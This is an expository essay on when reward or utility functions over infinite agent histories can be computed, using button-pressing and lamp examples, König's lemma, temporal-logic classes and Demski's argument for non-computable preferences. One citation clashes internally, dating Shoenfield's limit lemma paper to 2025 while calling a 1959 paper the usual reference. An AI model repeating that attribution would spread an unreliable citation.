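# Reward specifications that can only be verified in the limit

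## What does it mean for an objective to be verified only in the limit?

In the theory of rational agents, an objective is a rule that scores everything an agent does and observes. Theorists often let the agent run forever, so the rule takes an endless sequence of events and returns a single number. Some rules need little more than the start of the sequence, but others depend on all of it, and then a score can exist even though no finite record of the run shows what it is. Computable analysis, the branch of computability theory that studies what programs can do with infinite inputs, gives a way to sort these cases.

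The standard example is a button that the agent may press at any step. The button objective scores 1 if the agent ever presses it and 0 if it never does. We can record a run as an infinite string, with a 1 for each step where the agent presses the button and a 0 for each step where it doesn't. After three steps without a press, the record is 000. If a 1 appears later, the score is 1, and if the zeros continue forever, the score is 0. Both scores are still possible after a million zeros, but once a 1 appears, the score is 1 whatever happens later.

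Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses a version that gives 10 for pressing and −10 for never pressing (add 10 and divide by 20 to get back to 1 and 0). The obvious program searches the string for a 1 and outputs 10 when it finds one. On the all-zero string, it searches forever and outputs nothing. An objective is verified only in the limit when every complete run has a definite score but, on at least one run, a program cannot determine that score at any finite stage.

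### Histories, policies and scores

A history is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations, either up to the present or continued forever. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write it as a₁e₁a₂e₂..., where each a is an action and each e is the environment's response, made up of an observation and, in some settings, a reward. The strings of 0s and 1s above include only the part of the history that concerns the button.

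A policy is a rule, which may involve chance, for choosing the agent's next action after each finite history. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) define a policy as a map from finite histories to probabilities for the next action, and call it a strategy, as game theorists do.

An objective is a function that gives every infinite history a number, here always between 0 and 1. Many papers call it a utility function. A reward is a number that the agent receives at one time step. Adding up rewards is one way to make an objective, but many objectives can't naturally be written as a sum.

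The value of a policy is the expected score of the objective when the agent follows it. Suppose an agent presses the button with probability 1/10 at every step. The chance that it has not pressed after 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, about 12%, and this chance approaches zero as the number of steps grows, so the policy's value under the button objective is 1. Another agent tosses a fair coin at the start, presses at step 5 on heads and never presses on tails. Its policy has value 1/2, although each history it can produce scores either 0 or 1.

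### Four grades of computability

A program is given the infinite history h on its input tape. At each stage k, it prints a number φ(h, k), its current estimate of the score u(h). As Wyeth and Hutter point out, the program can have read only a finite initial part of the tape by then. The grades differ in how much we can infer about the true score from the printed number.

The best case is a computable objective, for which a program can print a number within any chosen accuracy 1/k of u(h) and then stop. Wyeth and colleagues prefer "estimable" because they find "computable" ambiguous.

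An objective is approximable from below, or lower semicomputable, if some program prints numbers φ(h, k) that never fall as k grows and that converge to u(h). At stage k, we know only that the score is at least φ(h, k). If that bound is 0.3, the true score could be anything from 0.3 to 1, and the output doesn't show when the bound will next rise. An objective is approximable from above, or upper semicomputable, if the printed numbers never rise and converge to u(h), so each one is an upper bound on the score.

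The weakest grade is limit-computable. The printed numbers converge to u(h) but may move both up and down, so a number printed at a finite stage does not give a lower or upper bound on u(h). Wyeth and colleagues describe this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

An objective is computable exactly when it is approximable both from below and from above. If one program produces rising lower bounds and another produces falling upper bounds, and both converge to the objective's value, we can run them until the gap is smaller than the accuracy we want. Conversely, if the objective is computable, we can estimate its value to within 1/k for every k. Subtracting 1/k from each estimate and keeping the highest result so far gives the rising lower bounds, while adding 1/k and keeping the lowest gives the falling upper bounds. Objectives that are computable, approximable from below,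 or approximable from above are all limit-computable, but many limit-computable objectives are none of these.

### Five objectives, classified

The table gives the output of the natural program for each of five objectives after each step of a history that begins 0 0 1 0 1 0. For the discounted sum, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step marked 1, and successive steps carry weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For the lamp, a 1 marks a failure.

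| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted sum: floor | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/32 | 5/32 |
| Discounted sum: ceiling | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 11/64 |
| "Pressed at some time" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The lamp never fails" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Pressed exactly once" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Pressed infinitely often" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

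The discounted sum of rewards is computable. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the weights remaining after n steps add up to 2⁻ⁿ, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the rest of the history can add at most that much to the score. Ten steps are enough to determine the score to within 1/1000. With a slower discount, in which each weight is 0.99 times the one before and all of them add up to 1, the same accuracy takes 688 steps. In both cases, the number of steps needed is known before the run starts.

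"Pressed at some time" is approximable from below but not from above. A program can approximate it from below by printing 0 until it reads a press and 1 from then on. If a program could approximate it from above, its ceilings on the all-zero history would have to sink towards 0, so at some stage it would print a ceiling below 1/2 after reading only finitely many zeros, say m. On a history with the same m zeros followed by a press, it would print the same ceiling at the same stage, and the ceiling would be false because this history scores 1. Much the same argument applies to the rising button objective, which scores 1 − 1/t for a first press at step t and which Wyeth and Hutter use as an example of an objective with no best policy.

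"The lamp never fails" is approximable from above but not from below. The verdict is 1 until the lamp first fails and 0 afterwards. Even after the lamp has burned for a thousand years, the guaranteed lower bound is still 0. The proof is the same as the button proof, with upper and lower bounds swapped.

The objective "pressed exactly once" is limit-computable. A program can print 0 until the first press, 1 after it, and 0 again if there is a second, so its verdict changes at most twice. Neither of the one-sided grades applies, because a ceiling below 1 set before any press could turn out false after one press, and a floor above 0 set after one press could turn out false after another.

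This is an example of what Putnam called a k-trial predicate in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965). A k-trial predicate is a yes-or-no question that some program answers in the limit with at most k changes of answer, for a fixed k. Putnam proved that a question about whole numbers has such a k exactly when it can be built with "and", "or" and "not" from questions whose "yes" a program can confirm in finite time. "Exactly once" can be built this way, as "at least once, and not at least twice". Putnam's construction allows two changes for each piece of the form "this and not that", which matches the table.

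Some limit-computable objectives have no fixed bound k on how many times the verdict can change. Suppose an objective counts the presses after the first one, up to a maximum of n, where n is the step of the first press. It scores a history 1 if the count is odd, and 0 if the count is even or there is no press. The verdict settles on every history, but it can change up to n times, and n can be arbitrarily large because the first press can come arbitrarily late.

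"Pressed infinitely often" is not even limit-computable. The program in the table prints the last symbol it read, which works if the presses eventually stop but fails on a history such as 010101.... No program converges to the right score on every history. Suppose one did. We could feed it zeros until it printed a number below 1/2, which it would have to do because a history that continues with zeros forever scores 0. We could then feed it presses until it printed a number above 1/2, because a history that continues with presses forever scores 1. If we kept alternating like this, the resulting history would contain infinitely many presses and so score 1, but the program would print a number below 1/2 infinitely often, so its output would never converge to 1.

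All five verdicts assume that every infinite string is a possible history, and they can change if some histories are ruled out. For example, if the button cannot be pressed after step 100, "pressed at some time" becomes computable, because the first 100 symbols decide it.

### Two obstacles

The arguments showing that a better program would not help in these examples depend only on the fact that a verdict at a finite stage rests on a finite part of the history. They do not depend on limits to what programs can compute. An objective can also be hard for a different reason, and people easily confuse the two because the verdicts look similar.

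Suppose the agent spends its first ten steps writing a program, and the objective scores 1 if that program would eventually halt and 0 if it would run forever. The natural method is to simulate the program for k steps at stage k and print 1 as soon as it halts. The halting objective is therefore approximable from below, like the button objective. It is not approximable from above either, because approximations from both sides would let a program decide every halting question, which Turing's theorem rules out. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, notes that such halting guesses change at most once, and that a current guess of 0 does not guarantee that later guesses will be 0. Both points also hold for the button objective.

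But here the history contains the answer from step 10 onwards. Any two histories that share those ten steps have the same score, and nobody learns anything about it by watching the agent longer. What is missing is a general method for getting the answer out. (For a particular program the answer may be easy. A program that prints one word and stops halts. No single program gives the right answer for all of them.)

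With the button, the finite history does not contain the answer. A small proposition of Lu's shows precisely how this differs from the halting objective. Suppose each possible situation has an observation and a correct answer. A rule that leads from observations to correct answers exists if and only if any two situations with the same observation have the same answer. This is because a rule must return the same output for the same observation, and if the answers agree, they define the rule. Now let the observation be "no press in the first n steps". This observation fits both a run in which the agent never presses the button and a run in which it presses at step n + 1, but the two runs need different answers. So no rule exists, computable or otherwise. For the halting objective, a rule does exist as a mathematical function, but no program computes it.

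The difference affects what would help verify each objective. Unlimited computing power, enough to answer any halting question at once, would settle the halting objective at step 10 but wouldn't help with the button objective. Seeing the whole endless history would reveal whether the agent ever presses the button, but would add no information about whether the program halts.

The halting problem can also make a discounted sum uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter state that a discounted sum of rewards is estimable whenever the weights have a finite total. Strictly, a program must also be able to bound the weight still to come. For example, we could run all programs in parallel and set the weight at step t to 2⁻ᵖ if program number p is the one found to halt at that step, and to 0 if none is. The total is finite and a program can compute each weight. But on a history that pays a reward of 1 at every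 step, the score is the sum of 2⁻ᵖ over all the programs that halt, and anyone who could compute it to any requested accuracy could tell from its binary digits which programs halt. Ordinary geometric discounts don't have this problem, but the example shows that an objective can be continuous, in the sense that longer initial parts of a history determine its score ever more closely, without being computable.

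Whether the agent ever presses the button can also become a halting question. Suppose the agent and its world are deterministic programs whose full source code is known. That finite code determines the whole infinite history, so asking whether the agent ever presses is the same as asking whether a program that simulates this history and stops at the first press ever halts. Demski remarks that an agent with its own source code still cannot necessarily tell whether it will press, and that this logical difficulty was the original point of the procrastination paradox, in which an agent always leaves the button for another day.

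Kelly (2003), in *Uncomputability*, builds on the similarity between the problem of induction and uncomputability. The problem of induction is how finite evidence can support a general claim. A familiar response is to treat inquiry as an unending process that converges to the truth without our ever knowing that it has done so. Kelly recommends the same attitude to formal questions that no program can decide. This seems right as a description of how the verdicts behave over time, but it gives no reason to expect that what removes one obstacle will remove the other.

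### Where limit computation comes from

The limit lemma, the basic theorem on limit computation, is due to Joseph Shoenfield (*On the arithmetical complexity of models*, 2025), and the usual reference is a 1959 paper. In March 1965 the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* printed papers on the subject by Gold and Putnam back to back. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold (1965) considered algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses, and counted a problem as solved in the limit if from some point on all the guesses are correct and the same. His definition already covered problems whose input is a whole infinite function, which is the kind of input an objective has. Putnam started from the ordinary decision procedure but let it revise its answer any finite number of times, and did not require that anyone be able to tell when it has finished. He noted that the user is never sure of having the correct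 answer, even after it has appeared. He also proved that such procedures can answer exactly those questions about whole numbers that can be written both as "there is an a such that for every b..." and as "for every a there is a b such that...", where the dots stand for something a program can check. The 1967 date that Lu and others give for Gold is that of *Language identification in the limit*, where he applied the same standard of success to a learner that has to identify a language from examples. Kelly's essay also draws on this work, and in the 2004 printing of *Uncomputability* he credits the basic idea to Putnam and Gold.

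The limit lemma states that a yes-or-no question about whole numbers is limit-computable exactly when an ordinary program with access to a halting oracle can answer it. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that always correctly answers whether a given program halts.

Suppose first that a guessing program exists. At each stage, ask the oracle whether a search for a later change of verdict would ever end. If it would not, the current verdict is final. If it would, move on one stage and ask again. The verdict does settle, so at some stage the oracle's reply is no. (Without the oracle there is in general no way to recognise that stage.)

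For the converse, take a program that consults the oracle. At stage k, replace each of the oracle's answers with "yes" if the program being asked about has halted within k steps and "no" if it has not. The original computation makes only finitely many queries, so from some stage on, all the substitute answers are correct, and so is the output.

Objectives need a stronger oracle, one that can answer halting questions about programs that may read the infinite tape holding the history. One question, whether a search of the tape for a 1 ever halts, settles the button objective. "Pressed exactly once" takes a second question, whether a search for a second 1 ever halts. An ordinary halting oracle has no access to the tape, so it can settle the halting objective but doesn't help with the button. Even the stronger oracle cannot settle "pressed infinitely often", which requires checking whether a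 press occurs between step n and step t, taking the limit as t goes to infinity, and then taking the limit of those results as n goes to infinity. Lu notes that each additional nested limit corresponds to one more layer of halting oracle.

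## Why must a computable objective give little weight to the far future?

If a program can compute an objective to any requested accuracy, then for each accuracy there is a step, the same for every history, after which nothing that happens can change the score by more than that accuracy. This follows because a program that has stopped has read only finitely many symbols, and an agent with finitely many actions and observations has only finitely many possible histories of each length. The matching result for functions of real numbers, that every computable one is continuous, is sometimes called the "Main Theorem of Recursive Analysis" (Ziegler, 2006, *Real Hypercomputation and Degrees of Discontinuity*).

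### From a program that stops to a horizon

Suppose a program computes the objective u. We give it a history h and ask for accuracy ε/2. It reads some finite number n of symbols, prints a number q, and stops. On any other history that begins with the same n symbols, it does the same computation and prints the same q. The values of u on the two histories are both within ε/2 of q, so they are within ε of each other. Since this works for every ε > 0, u is continuous at h.

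Wyeth and Hutter define continuity using the lowest and highest scores (strictly, the infimum and supremum) over all continuations of a finite history. The objective u is continuous if, for every history h, both converge to u(h) as we read more of h.

So far n may differ from one history to the next. To get a single number that works for all of them, call a finite history unfinished if the program, given that history, tries to read another symbol before it stops. Every initial part of an unfinished history is also unfinished. Suppose there were unfinished histories of every length. There are only finitely many possible first symbols, so at least one of them begins infinitely many unfinished histories. For the same reason, infinitely many of those histories share a second symbol, and we can keep choosing symbols this way forever. This gives an infinite history whose initial parts are all unfinished.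 The program never stops on that history, which contradicts the assumption that it computes u. So there are no unfinished histories of some length H, and any two histories that share their first H symbols have scores within ε of each other.

The repeated choice in this argument is an application of König's lemma, which states that an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each node contains an infinite path. The lemma is one way of saying that the space of histories is compact. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, get H from a standard theorem about continuous functions on compact spaces, and add that a program can compute H from ε. They need to compute H to turn a learning problem into one of fixed length. One way is to run the objective's program on all histories of length 1, then on all those of length 2,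 and so on, until it finishes on every history of the current length. König's lemma guarantees that the search ends, but it can take a long time, because with two possible symbols per step there are about 7 × 10¹⁹ histories of length 66.

The result is stricter for yes-or-no objectives, where every score is 0 or 1. With ε = 1/2, two scores within ε of each other must be equal, so the first H symbols determine the score exactly. Every computable yes-or-no objective therefore has a deadline. Conversely, any yes-or-no objective with a deadline can be computed from a finite table of answers.

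That last point applies even to the question of whether a program written in the agent's first ten steps would halt. If each step carries one of finitely many symbols, ten steps allow only finitely many programs, so some finite table lists the right answers, even if nobody knows which table it is. The question is uncomputable only if the program can be arbitrarily long, for instance because a single step can carry any whole number.

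### How far away is the horizon?

Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, the first has weight 1, and each later weight is 0.9 times the one before. The weighted total then lies between 0 and 10. After H steps, the remaining weights add up to 0.9ᴴ/(1 − 0.9), or 10 × 0.9ᴴ. This sum is 3.49 after 10 steps, 0.985 after 22 and 0.097 after 44, and it first falls below 0.01 after 66 steps. The first 66 rewards therefore determine the total to within 0.01, whatever the later rewards are.

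Yang and colleagues use the same bound, multiplied by the largest possible reward, to show that a program can compute the objective of a simple reward machine, a finite automaton that gives discounted rewards depending on past events. Their printed formula for H mistakenly divides by log₂ γ rounded up to a whole number, where γ is the discount factor. The rounded value is 0 for every γ between 1/2 and 1. Solving the bound for H directly avoids this problem, and their conclusion still holds.

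The theorem sets no limit on how large H can be. "The agent presses the button within the first 10¹⁰⁰ steps" is a computable objective, and it gives full weight to a press at the last of those steps. At one step per second, reaching that step would take far longer than the present age of the universe. Computability requires only that the weight eventually becomes small and that a program can work out when.

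The button objective has no such H. For any H, a history in which the button is never pressed and one in which it is first pressed at step H + 1 agree on the first H steps, but the former scores 0 and the latter scores 1. Under the rising button objective, the scores of these two histories differ by 1 − 1/(H + 1), which grows as H increases.

The button objective is discontinuous only at the history in which the button is never pressed. It is continuous at any history that contains a press, because every history that starts the same way through the press also scores 1. The one exception matters because an agent that always decides to wait one more step produces the never-pressed history, and Wyeth and Hutter's proof that a best policy exists would need continuity there.

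### What fails with infinitely many observations

Suppose the agent's first observation can be any whole number n, and the objective scores 1 if the agent presses the button within the next n steps. A program can compute this objective by reading n, reading n more steps and stopping. But no single H works, because n can be larger than any H. König's argument fails at the first choice. There are unfinished histories of every length, but those that begin with a given n have a maximum length, so no first symbol leaves infinitely many. The objective is continuous at every history but has no common horizon.

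Computable scores can also be unbounded, but only if there are infinitely many possible symbols. With finitely many symbols, there are only finitely many initial parts up to the horizon for accuracy 1, and each determines the score to within 1, so the score is bounded. If observations can be any whole number, the value of the first observation is a computable objective with no upper limit.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, shows that an unbounded objective can make the expected score of every policy infinite or undefined. This happens when the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a positive lower bound that a program can compute, and when a program can find finite histories that guarantee arbitrarily high scores. Actions and observations can come from any set of whole numbers. Short programs can produce numbers larger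 than any computable function of the program's length, so infinitely many environments give scores so high that the score multiplied by the environment's probability is at least 1. De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be to use a bounded objective.

### The topology of the weaker grades

An objective that is only approximable from below satisfies half of the continuity condition. The definition in *E-variables and tests of randomness for distribution classes* (2026) makes this easy to see. Translated to histories, it requires a program that lists pairs of a finite history and a floor on u that holds for every continuation of that history. The floors listed for the initial parts of h must come arbitrarily close to u(h). For the button objective, the program lists a floor of 1 for each finite history that contains a press and a floor of 0 for every other one.

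For any history h and any ε > 0, some listed floor exceeds u(h) − ε and covers every history that begins with the same finite part. Histories close enough to h therefore cannot score much less than h, although they may score much more. This property is called lower semicontinuity. It allows scores to jump from 0 at the never-pressed history to 1 at nearby histories. Approximation from above instead gives upper semicontinuity, so scores near the history in which the lamp never fails may jump down but not up.

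For a limit-computable objective, the program's estimate at any fixed stage k depends on only a finite part of the history, so it is a continuous function of the history. The objective is the pointwise limit of these functions, meaning that the limit as k grows is taken separately at each history. The stage at which the estimates get close to the true score may vary without bound across histories.

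Limit-computability still restricts the objective quite a lot. By a theorem of Baire, if a function on a space like this one is a pointwise limit of continuous functions, then every finite history has an infinite continuation at which the function is continuous. "Pressed exactly once" meets this condition, because any finite history can be continued to include two or more presses, and the objective is continuous at every such infinite history. "Pressed infinitely often" is continuous nowhere, because after any finite history the presses may stop or go on forever. This gives a second proof that it is not limit-computable.

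More computing power does not remove these restrictions, just as it did not help with the button. Ziegler's *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* points out that even with an oracle, a computable real function must be continuous, and the same holds for objectives. Conversely, any continuous objective is computable with an oracle that supplies a horizon for each accuracy and an approximate score for each initial part of that length.

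Ziegler's paper also covers programs whose input, like their output, is only a converging sequence of approximations, and finds that functions computed in this way are again continuous. Something similar applies to the button objective, which is limit-computable only because recorded presses are permanent. If each log entry could be corrected a finite number of times, no program could find the score in the limit. Given any proposed program, we could feed it zeros until its estimate fell below 1/2, enter a press at step 1 and wait for the estimate to rise above 1/2, then permanently erase that press, wait for the estimate to fall again, enter a press at step 2, and so on. Every entry ends up as 0, so the true score is 0, but the estimate rises above 1/2 infinitely often and therefore doesn't converge to 0.

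### The classes used in program verification

Researchers who verify programs classify requirements on endless runs in much the same way. The standard reference is Manna and Pnueli's *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (1987). In the table, an initial part of a history "passes" if it meets some test that a program can run on it. The last column gives the grade of the objective that scores 1 when a history meets the requirement and 0 otherwise.

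| Class | Requirement | Example | Set of histories | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Every initial part passes | The lamp never fails | Closed | Approximable from above |
| Guarantee | Some initial part passes | Pressed at some time | Open | Approximable from below |
| Obligation | "And", "or" and "not" applied to the classes above | Pressed exactly once | Finite combination of open sets | Limit-computable, with a fixed bound on changes of verdict |
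| Recurrence | Infinitely many initial parts pass | Pressed infinitely often | Countable intersection of open sets | In general not limit-computable |
| Persistence | All but finitely many initial parts pass | From some step on, the lamp stays lit | Countable union of closed sets | In general not limit-computable |

A requirement that belongs to both safety and guarantee has a deadline, by the argument about yes-or-no objectives, and is computable.

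Similarly, one level up, a yes-or-no objective is limit-computable exactly when it belongs to both recurrence and persistence. If a verdict always settles, then "the verdict is 1 infinitely often" and "the verdict is 1 from some stage on" describe the same histories, so the objective is in both classes. For the converse, suppose the objective is in both classes. Then one test succeeds on infinitely many initial parts of a history exactly when the score is 1, and another does so exactly when the score is 0. A program can print 1 whenever the first test succeeds, print 0 whenever the second does, and otherwise repeat its last verdict. On each history, one test eventually stops succeeding and the other doesn't, so the verdict settles on the right answer.

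Yang and colleagues, citing Manna and Pnueli, note that linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", reaches only the "first two-and-half levels" of the Borel hierarchy. That hierarchy ranks sets by how many rounds of countable unions and intersections it takes to build them from open sets. The button objective ("eventually pressed") is about as simple as a formula in this language can be, so even a simple specification can be uncomputable.

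Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985) divides requirements differently, into safety and liveness. A liveness requirement is one that the run can still meet after any finite history. "Pressed at some time" is a liveness requirement, but "pressed within three steps" is not, because a run that starts with 000 can no longer meet it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement is the conjunction of a safety requirement and a liveness requirement. For example, "pressed exactly once" combines the safety requirement "never pressed twice", which a finite history can refute, with the liveness requirement "pressed at some time".

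### The arithmetical hierarchy of real functions

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks questions by the quantifiers needed to state them. A question is Σ⁰₁ if it asks whether some a meets a condition that a program can check, and Π⁰₁ if it asks whether every a meets such a condition. The two forms in Putnam's theorem are one level higher. The form that begins "there is an a" is Σ⁰₂, and the form that begins "for every a" is Π⁰₂. A question that is both Σ⁰ₙ and Π⁰ₙ is called Δ⁰ₙ.

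Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends these labels to real-valued functions. Computable functions are Δ⁰₁, those approximable from below are Σ⁰₁, those approximable from above are Π⁰₁, and limit-computable functions are Δ⁰₂.

Leike's functions take finite strings as input. A program can read a finite string to the end, so continuity imposes no restriction, and a function's grade measures only how hard it is to compute. For functions on infinite histories, the same grades also reflect how much of the answer any finite part of the input contains.

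*Effective recurrence for computable measure-preserving transformations* (2026) extends the grades to infinite inputs and to every level n. It calls a function n-lower-semicomputable if "the score is above q" is a Σ⁰ₙ condition, uniformly in the fraction q, and n-upper-semicomputable if the same holds for "the score is below q". A function is n-computable if it is both. For n = 1 these are the familiar grades, and 2-computable amounts to limit-computable. "Pressed infinitely often" means that for every step there is a later press. This is a Π⁰₂ condition, so the objective is 2-upper-semicomputable. It is not limit-computable because it is not 2-lower-semicomputable.

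Approximating a real-valued score can be easier than comparing it with a threshold. Suppose an objective scores 2⁻ᵐ if the agent presses m times and 0 if it presses infinitely often. A program can approximate the score from above by halving its estimate at each press. But the score is above 0 exactly when the agent presses only finitely often, and no program can determine that, even in the limit.

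*S2a-reducibility and differentiation in Martin-Löf random reals* (2026) uses the fact that the sum of two functions approximable from above is also approximable from above, and likewise for below. The difference of two such functions may not be approximable from either side. For example, "pressed exactly once" equals "pressed at least once" minus "pressed at least twice". Both of these are approximable from below, but their difference is approximable from neither side. A designer who rewards one open-ended event and penalises another can easily create a reward with the same problem.

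For someone who has to use the numbers, the biggest loss comes when they are no longer computable. Leike and Hutter, in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), compare a limit-computing program to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever we stop it. Such a program lacks effective convergence, which Boche, Pohl and Poor describe in *Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem* (2026). With effective convergence, a program can compute in advance a stage after which the error stays below any chosen bound. Boche and his coauthors single out autonomous systems that must guarantee error bounds without human support as a case where this matters.

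### Would a different encoding help?

One objection is that the button objective is uncomputable only because of how we write histories down. Demski discusses a code whose first bit is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does, followed by the usual record. A program can then compute the score by reading one bit. He replies that this code includes a string that describes no possible world, a 1 followed by zeros forever. He challenges critics to find a code that makes the button objective computable, describes every world and contains no invalid strings, though he doesn't claim the matter is clear.

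An easy way to meet the literal challenge is to have the spare string describe a world that already has a description, such as the one in which the agent presses at step 1 and never again. Every string then describes a world, every world has a string, and the first bit still gives the score. But a program can no longer recover the history from the code. If it has read a 1 and then a thousand zeros, it cannot determine whether the agent pressed at step 1, because the agent did if the zeros go on forever and did not if another 1 appears.

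So we should also require that a program can print the history, step by step, from its description. Then, by compactness, no code with a finite alphabet lets a program compute the objective. For each n, take a string that describes a world whose first press comes at step n. By the same repeated choice as in König's lemma, there is a string s such that every initial part of s also begins infinitely many of these strings. To print the first m events described by s, the program reads finitely many symbols, and those symbols also begin a description of a world whose first press comes after step m. So the first m events contain no press. Since this holds for every m, s describes the never-pressed world and scores 0. A program that computed the objective from the code would therefore print a number below 1/2 for s after reading some finite part of it. But that part also begins descriptions of worlds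 that score 1, so the program would print the same number for those worlds, and it would be wrong.

In Demski's code, s is the string he calls invalid. Excluding it makes the objective computable on the remaining strings, but someone must then check that the description is valid. After a 1 followed by a million zeros, we still can't tell whether it is, so we could wait indefinitely for proof that the first bit was correct, just as we could for a press.

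The objection is right that these grades depend on the form of the input. Sorg (2026), in *Foundational Analysis of the Solvability Complexity Index*, makes this point about a related measure, the number of nested limits a problem needs. He argues that this number depends on an explicit choice of what information the algorithm may consult. But that choice is constrained for an agent that acts in time, because the agent and its overseer receive events in the order they happen, so somebody would have to write Demski's first bit before the agent had done anything.

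## Are there good reasons to want an objective that is not computable?

Some people may want the button pressed eventually and not care when. No computable objective expresses that preference, because under any computable objective, a first press makes almost no difference if it comes late enough. We can either treat the preference as a mistake or stop requiring objectives to be computable. Demski argues for the second option in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*.

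Demski argues against a view he calls "reductive utility", which holds that an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, or worlds, that its preferences are a function assigning each world a number, and that this function is computable. He lists reasons to find the third claim attractive. An agent has to use its utility function in calculations, so it should be able to evaluate it. It is also hard to say what it would mean for a computable agent to have uncomputable preferences, and the requirement seems to have no drawback. The button example shows a drawback, which is that the agent cannot have the button objective. Demski grants that a defender might welcome this, since such an agent avoids the procrastination paradox.

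Demski worried that he might be attacking a straw man. Ben Pace wrote in a review of the post that he had held the view Demski was attacking when he first read the post, but could not recall why it mattered that utility was computable. Demski later explained that he had combined three points as "a false dichotomy for illustration". The first two are that beliefs can be about events instead of worlds, and that preferences can be too. The third, which is the relevant one here, is that if preferences are about events, there is less reason to expect a computable function on worlds to underlie them.

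### Expectations about events

The framework that Demski recommends comes from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. It starts with events, such as "the agent presses at step 3", which we can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Each event A has a probability P(A) and, if that is not zero, a desirability V(A), which does the work of an expected score given A. The two must fit together. If A and B cannot both happen, then

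V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

A world would be an event so specific that nobody could add any detail to it. The framework does not need worlds, and under the usual axioms there are none, because every event divides into smaller ones. Desirability therefore does not have to come from a function on worlds.

Demski applies this to the button. To put numbers on his example, suppose the agent believes that it will first press at step t with probability 1/2ᵗ⁺¹, for a total of 1/2 over all t, and that it will never press with probability 1/2. The desirability of its situation is the probability that it presses at some time, which starts at 1/2. After n steps without a press, Bayes' rule gives 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), so desirability falls to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9 over the first three steps, and to 1/1025 after ten. These values are coherent. For example, "press at step 1" has probability 1/4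 and desirability 1, "no press at step 1" has probability 3/4 and desirability 1/3, and their weighted average is the initial 1/2.

The agent needs only one fraction per step, which it can compute exactly, and it never evaluates the button objective on an infinite history. It can calculate that pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1/3, so, as Demski remarks, it would press immediately.

This works because the agent's beliefs are simple. The longest review of the post points out that with other computable beliefs about when the presses come, the probability of an eventual press is uncomputable. Coherence is also a weak standard. Demski concedes that an agent can coherently expect to stop procrastinating yet never stop.

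### What computable preferences require

Most theories of rational choice require an agent to have preferences over much more than the events it happens to think about. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed that an agent can consistently rank any two gambles, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. They also assumed that mixing two gambles with the same third one does not reverse their order, and that no gamble is infinitely better or worse than another. They proved that an agent meets these conditions exactly when there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Their proof does not establish whether that function is computable.

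Lopez-Wild (2024), in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, adds a condition that guarantees it. Call a gamble simple if it spreads rational probabilities over finitely many outcomes from a fixed countable list. The preferences must be "computable continuous", which has two parts:

- If one gamble is strictly better than another, so is every gamble close enough to it, and likewise for strictly worse.
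- For each simple gamble, a program can list everything strictly better than it and everything strictly worse. (There are uncountably many gambles, so the program lists small regions that together cover the right ones.)

The condition does not require a program that recognises ties. If two gambles are equally good, a program that searches both lists may run forever.

Under this condition, the utility function can be computed from the preferences alone. We pick two simple gambles R and S, with S better, and give them utilities 0 and 1. To find the utility of a gamble between them, we compare it with mixtures that yield S with probability q and R otherwise. If it is better than the mixture with q = 0.6 and worse than the one with q = 0.7, its utility is between 0.6 and 0.7, and more comparisons narrow the range as far as we like. Lopez-Wild proves the converse only for outcome spaces that are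 compact in a computable sense, and leaves the general case open. Infinite histories with finitely many possible actions and observations form such a space, so preferences over gambles on these histories satisfy the conditions exactly when they come from a computable objective.

The button preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's original conditions, because they come from an expected score, but they fail Lopez-Wild's. Let D be a gamble with an even chance of a press at step 1 or no press ever, so D is worth 1/2. The certainty of no press is worth 0, so it is worse than D. The certainty of a first press at step n is worth 1, so it is better than D. But these two certainties are identical for the first n − 1 steps, so they become arbitrarily close as n grows. Gambles that are better than D can therefore be arbitrarily close to one that is worse than D.

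Only half of the condition fails. A program can list every gamble better than D by searching for those that make a press within some finite number of steps more than 50% likely, but no program can list every gamble worse than D. In terms of preferences, this is what it means for the button objective to be approximable from below but not from above.

Lopez-Wild argues that humans, other animals and algorithms are most likely computable agents, and infers that their probabilities and utilities are computable functions. Demski can accept that the agent is computable but reject the inference. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting, the agent must compare every pair of distributions, including ones it would never believe in. In the Jeffrey–Bolker setting, it has one set of beliefs and compares only what those beliefs imply about different events. A program can sometimes do the second task when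 no program could do the first, as in the example with the probabilities 1/2ᵗ⁺¹.

### Does anyone need such an objective?

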